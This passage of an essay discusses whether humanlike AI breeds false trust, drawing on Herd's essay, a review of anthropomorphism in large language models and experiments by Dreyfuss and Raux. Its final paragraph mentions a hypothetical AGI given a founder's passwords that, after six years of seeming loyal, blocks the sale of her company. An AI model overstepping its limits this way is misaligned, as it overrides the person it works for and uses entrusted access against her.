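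One reader of Herd's essay worried that people would respond to humanlike AI with affection instead of alarm, since some have already fallen in love with chatbots. Herd replied that affection would blind some people but others would see the danger.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives more evidence for false trust. It describes how readily people see minds in things that behave in suggestive ways. In a classic experiment, viewers who watched triangles and circles move about described pursuit, fear and escape. The review compares seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, and suggests that knowing the writer is a machine may not stop people from responding to it as a person. They may then follow its advice as they would a friend's or an expert's.

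The experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux support both sides. People misjudged the AI more often when it looked human, which fits the worry about trust. But a chatbot's strange mistakes put parents off, as Herd would predict. Neither experiment measured whether people became more cautious about giving an AI power.

Herd's alarm depends on a machine seeming human and then doing something alien. The more closely an AGI resembled a person, the fewer such warnings people would get. The founder's AGI gave none in six years. Maya could foresee that it would block the sale because she thought of it as a loyal colleague, but the founder had thought of it the same way when she gave it the passwords.
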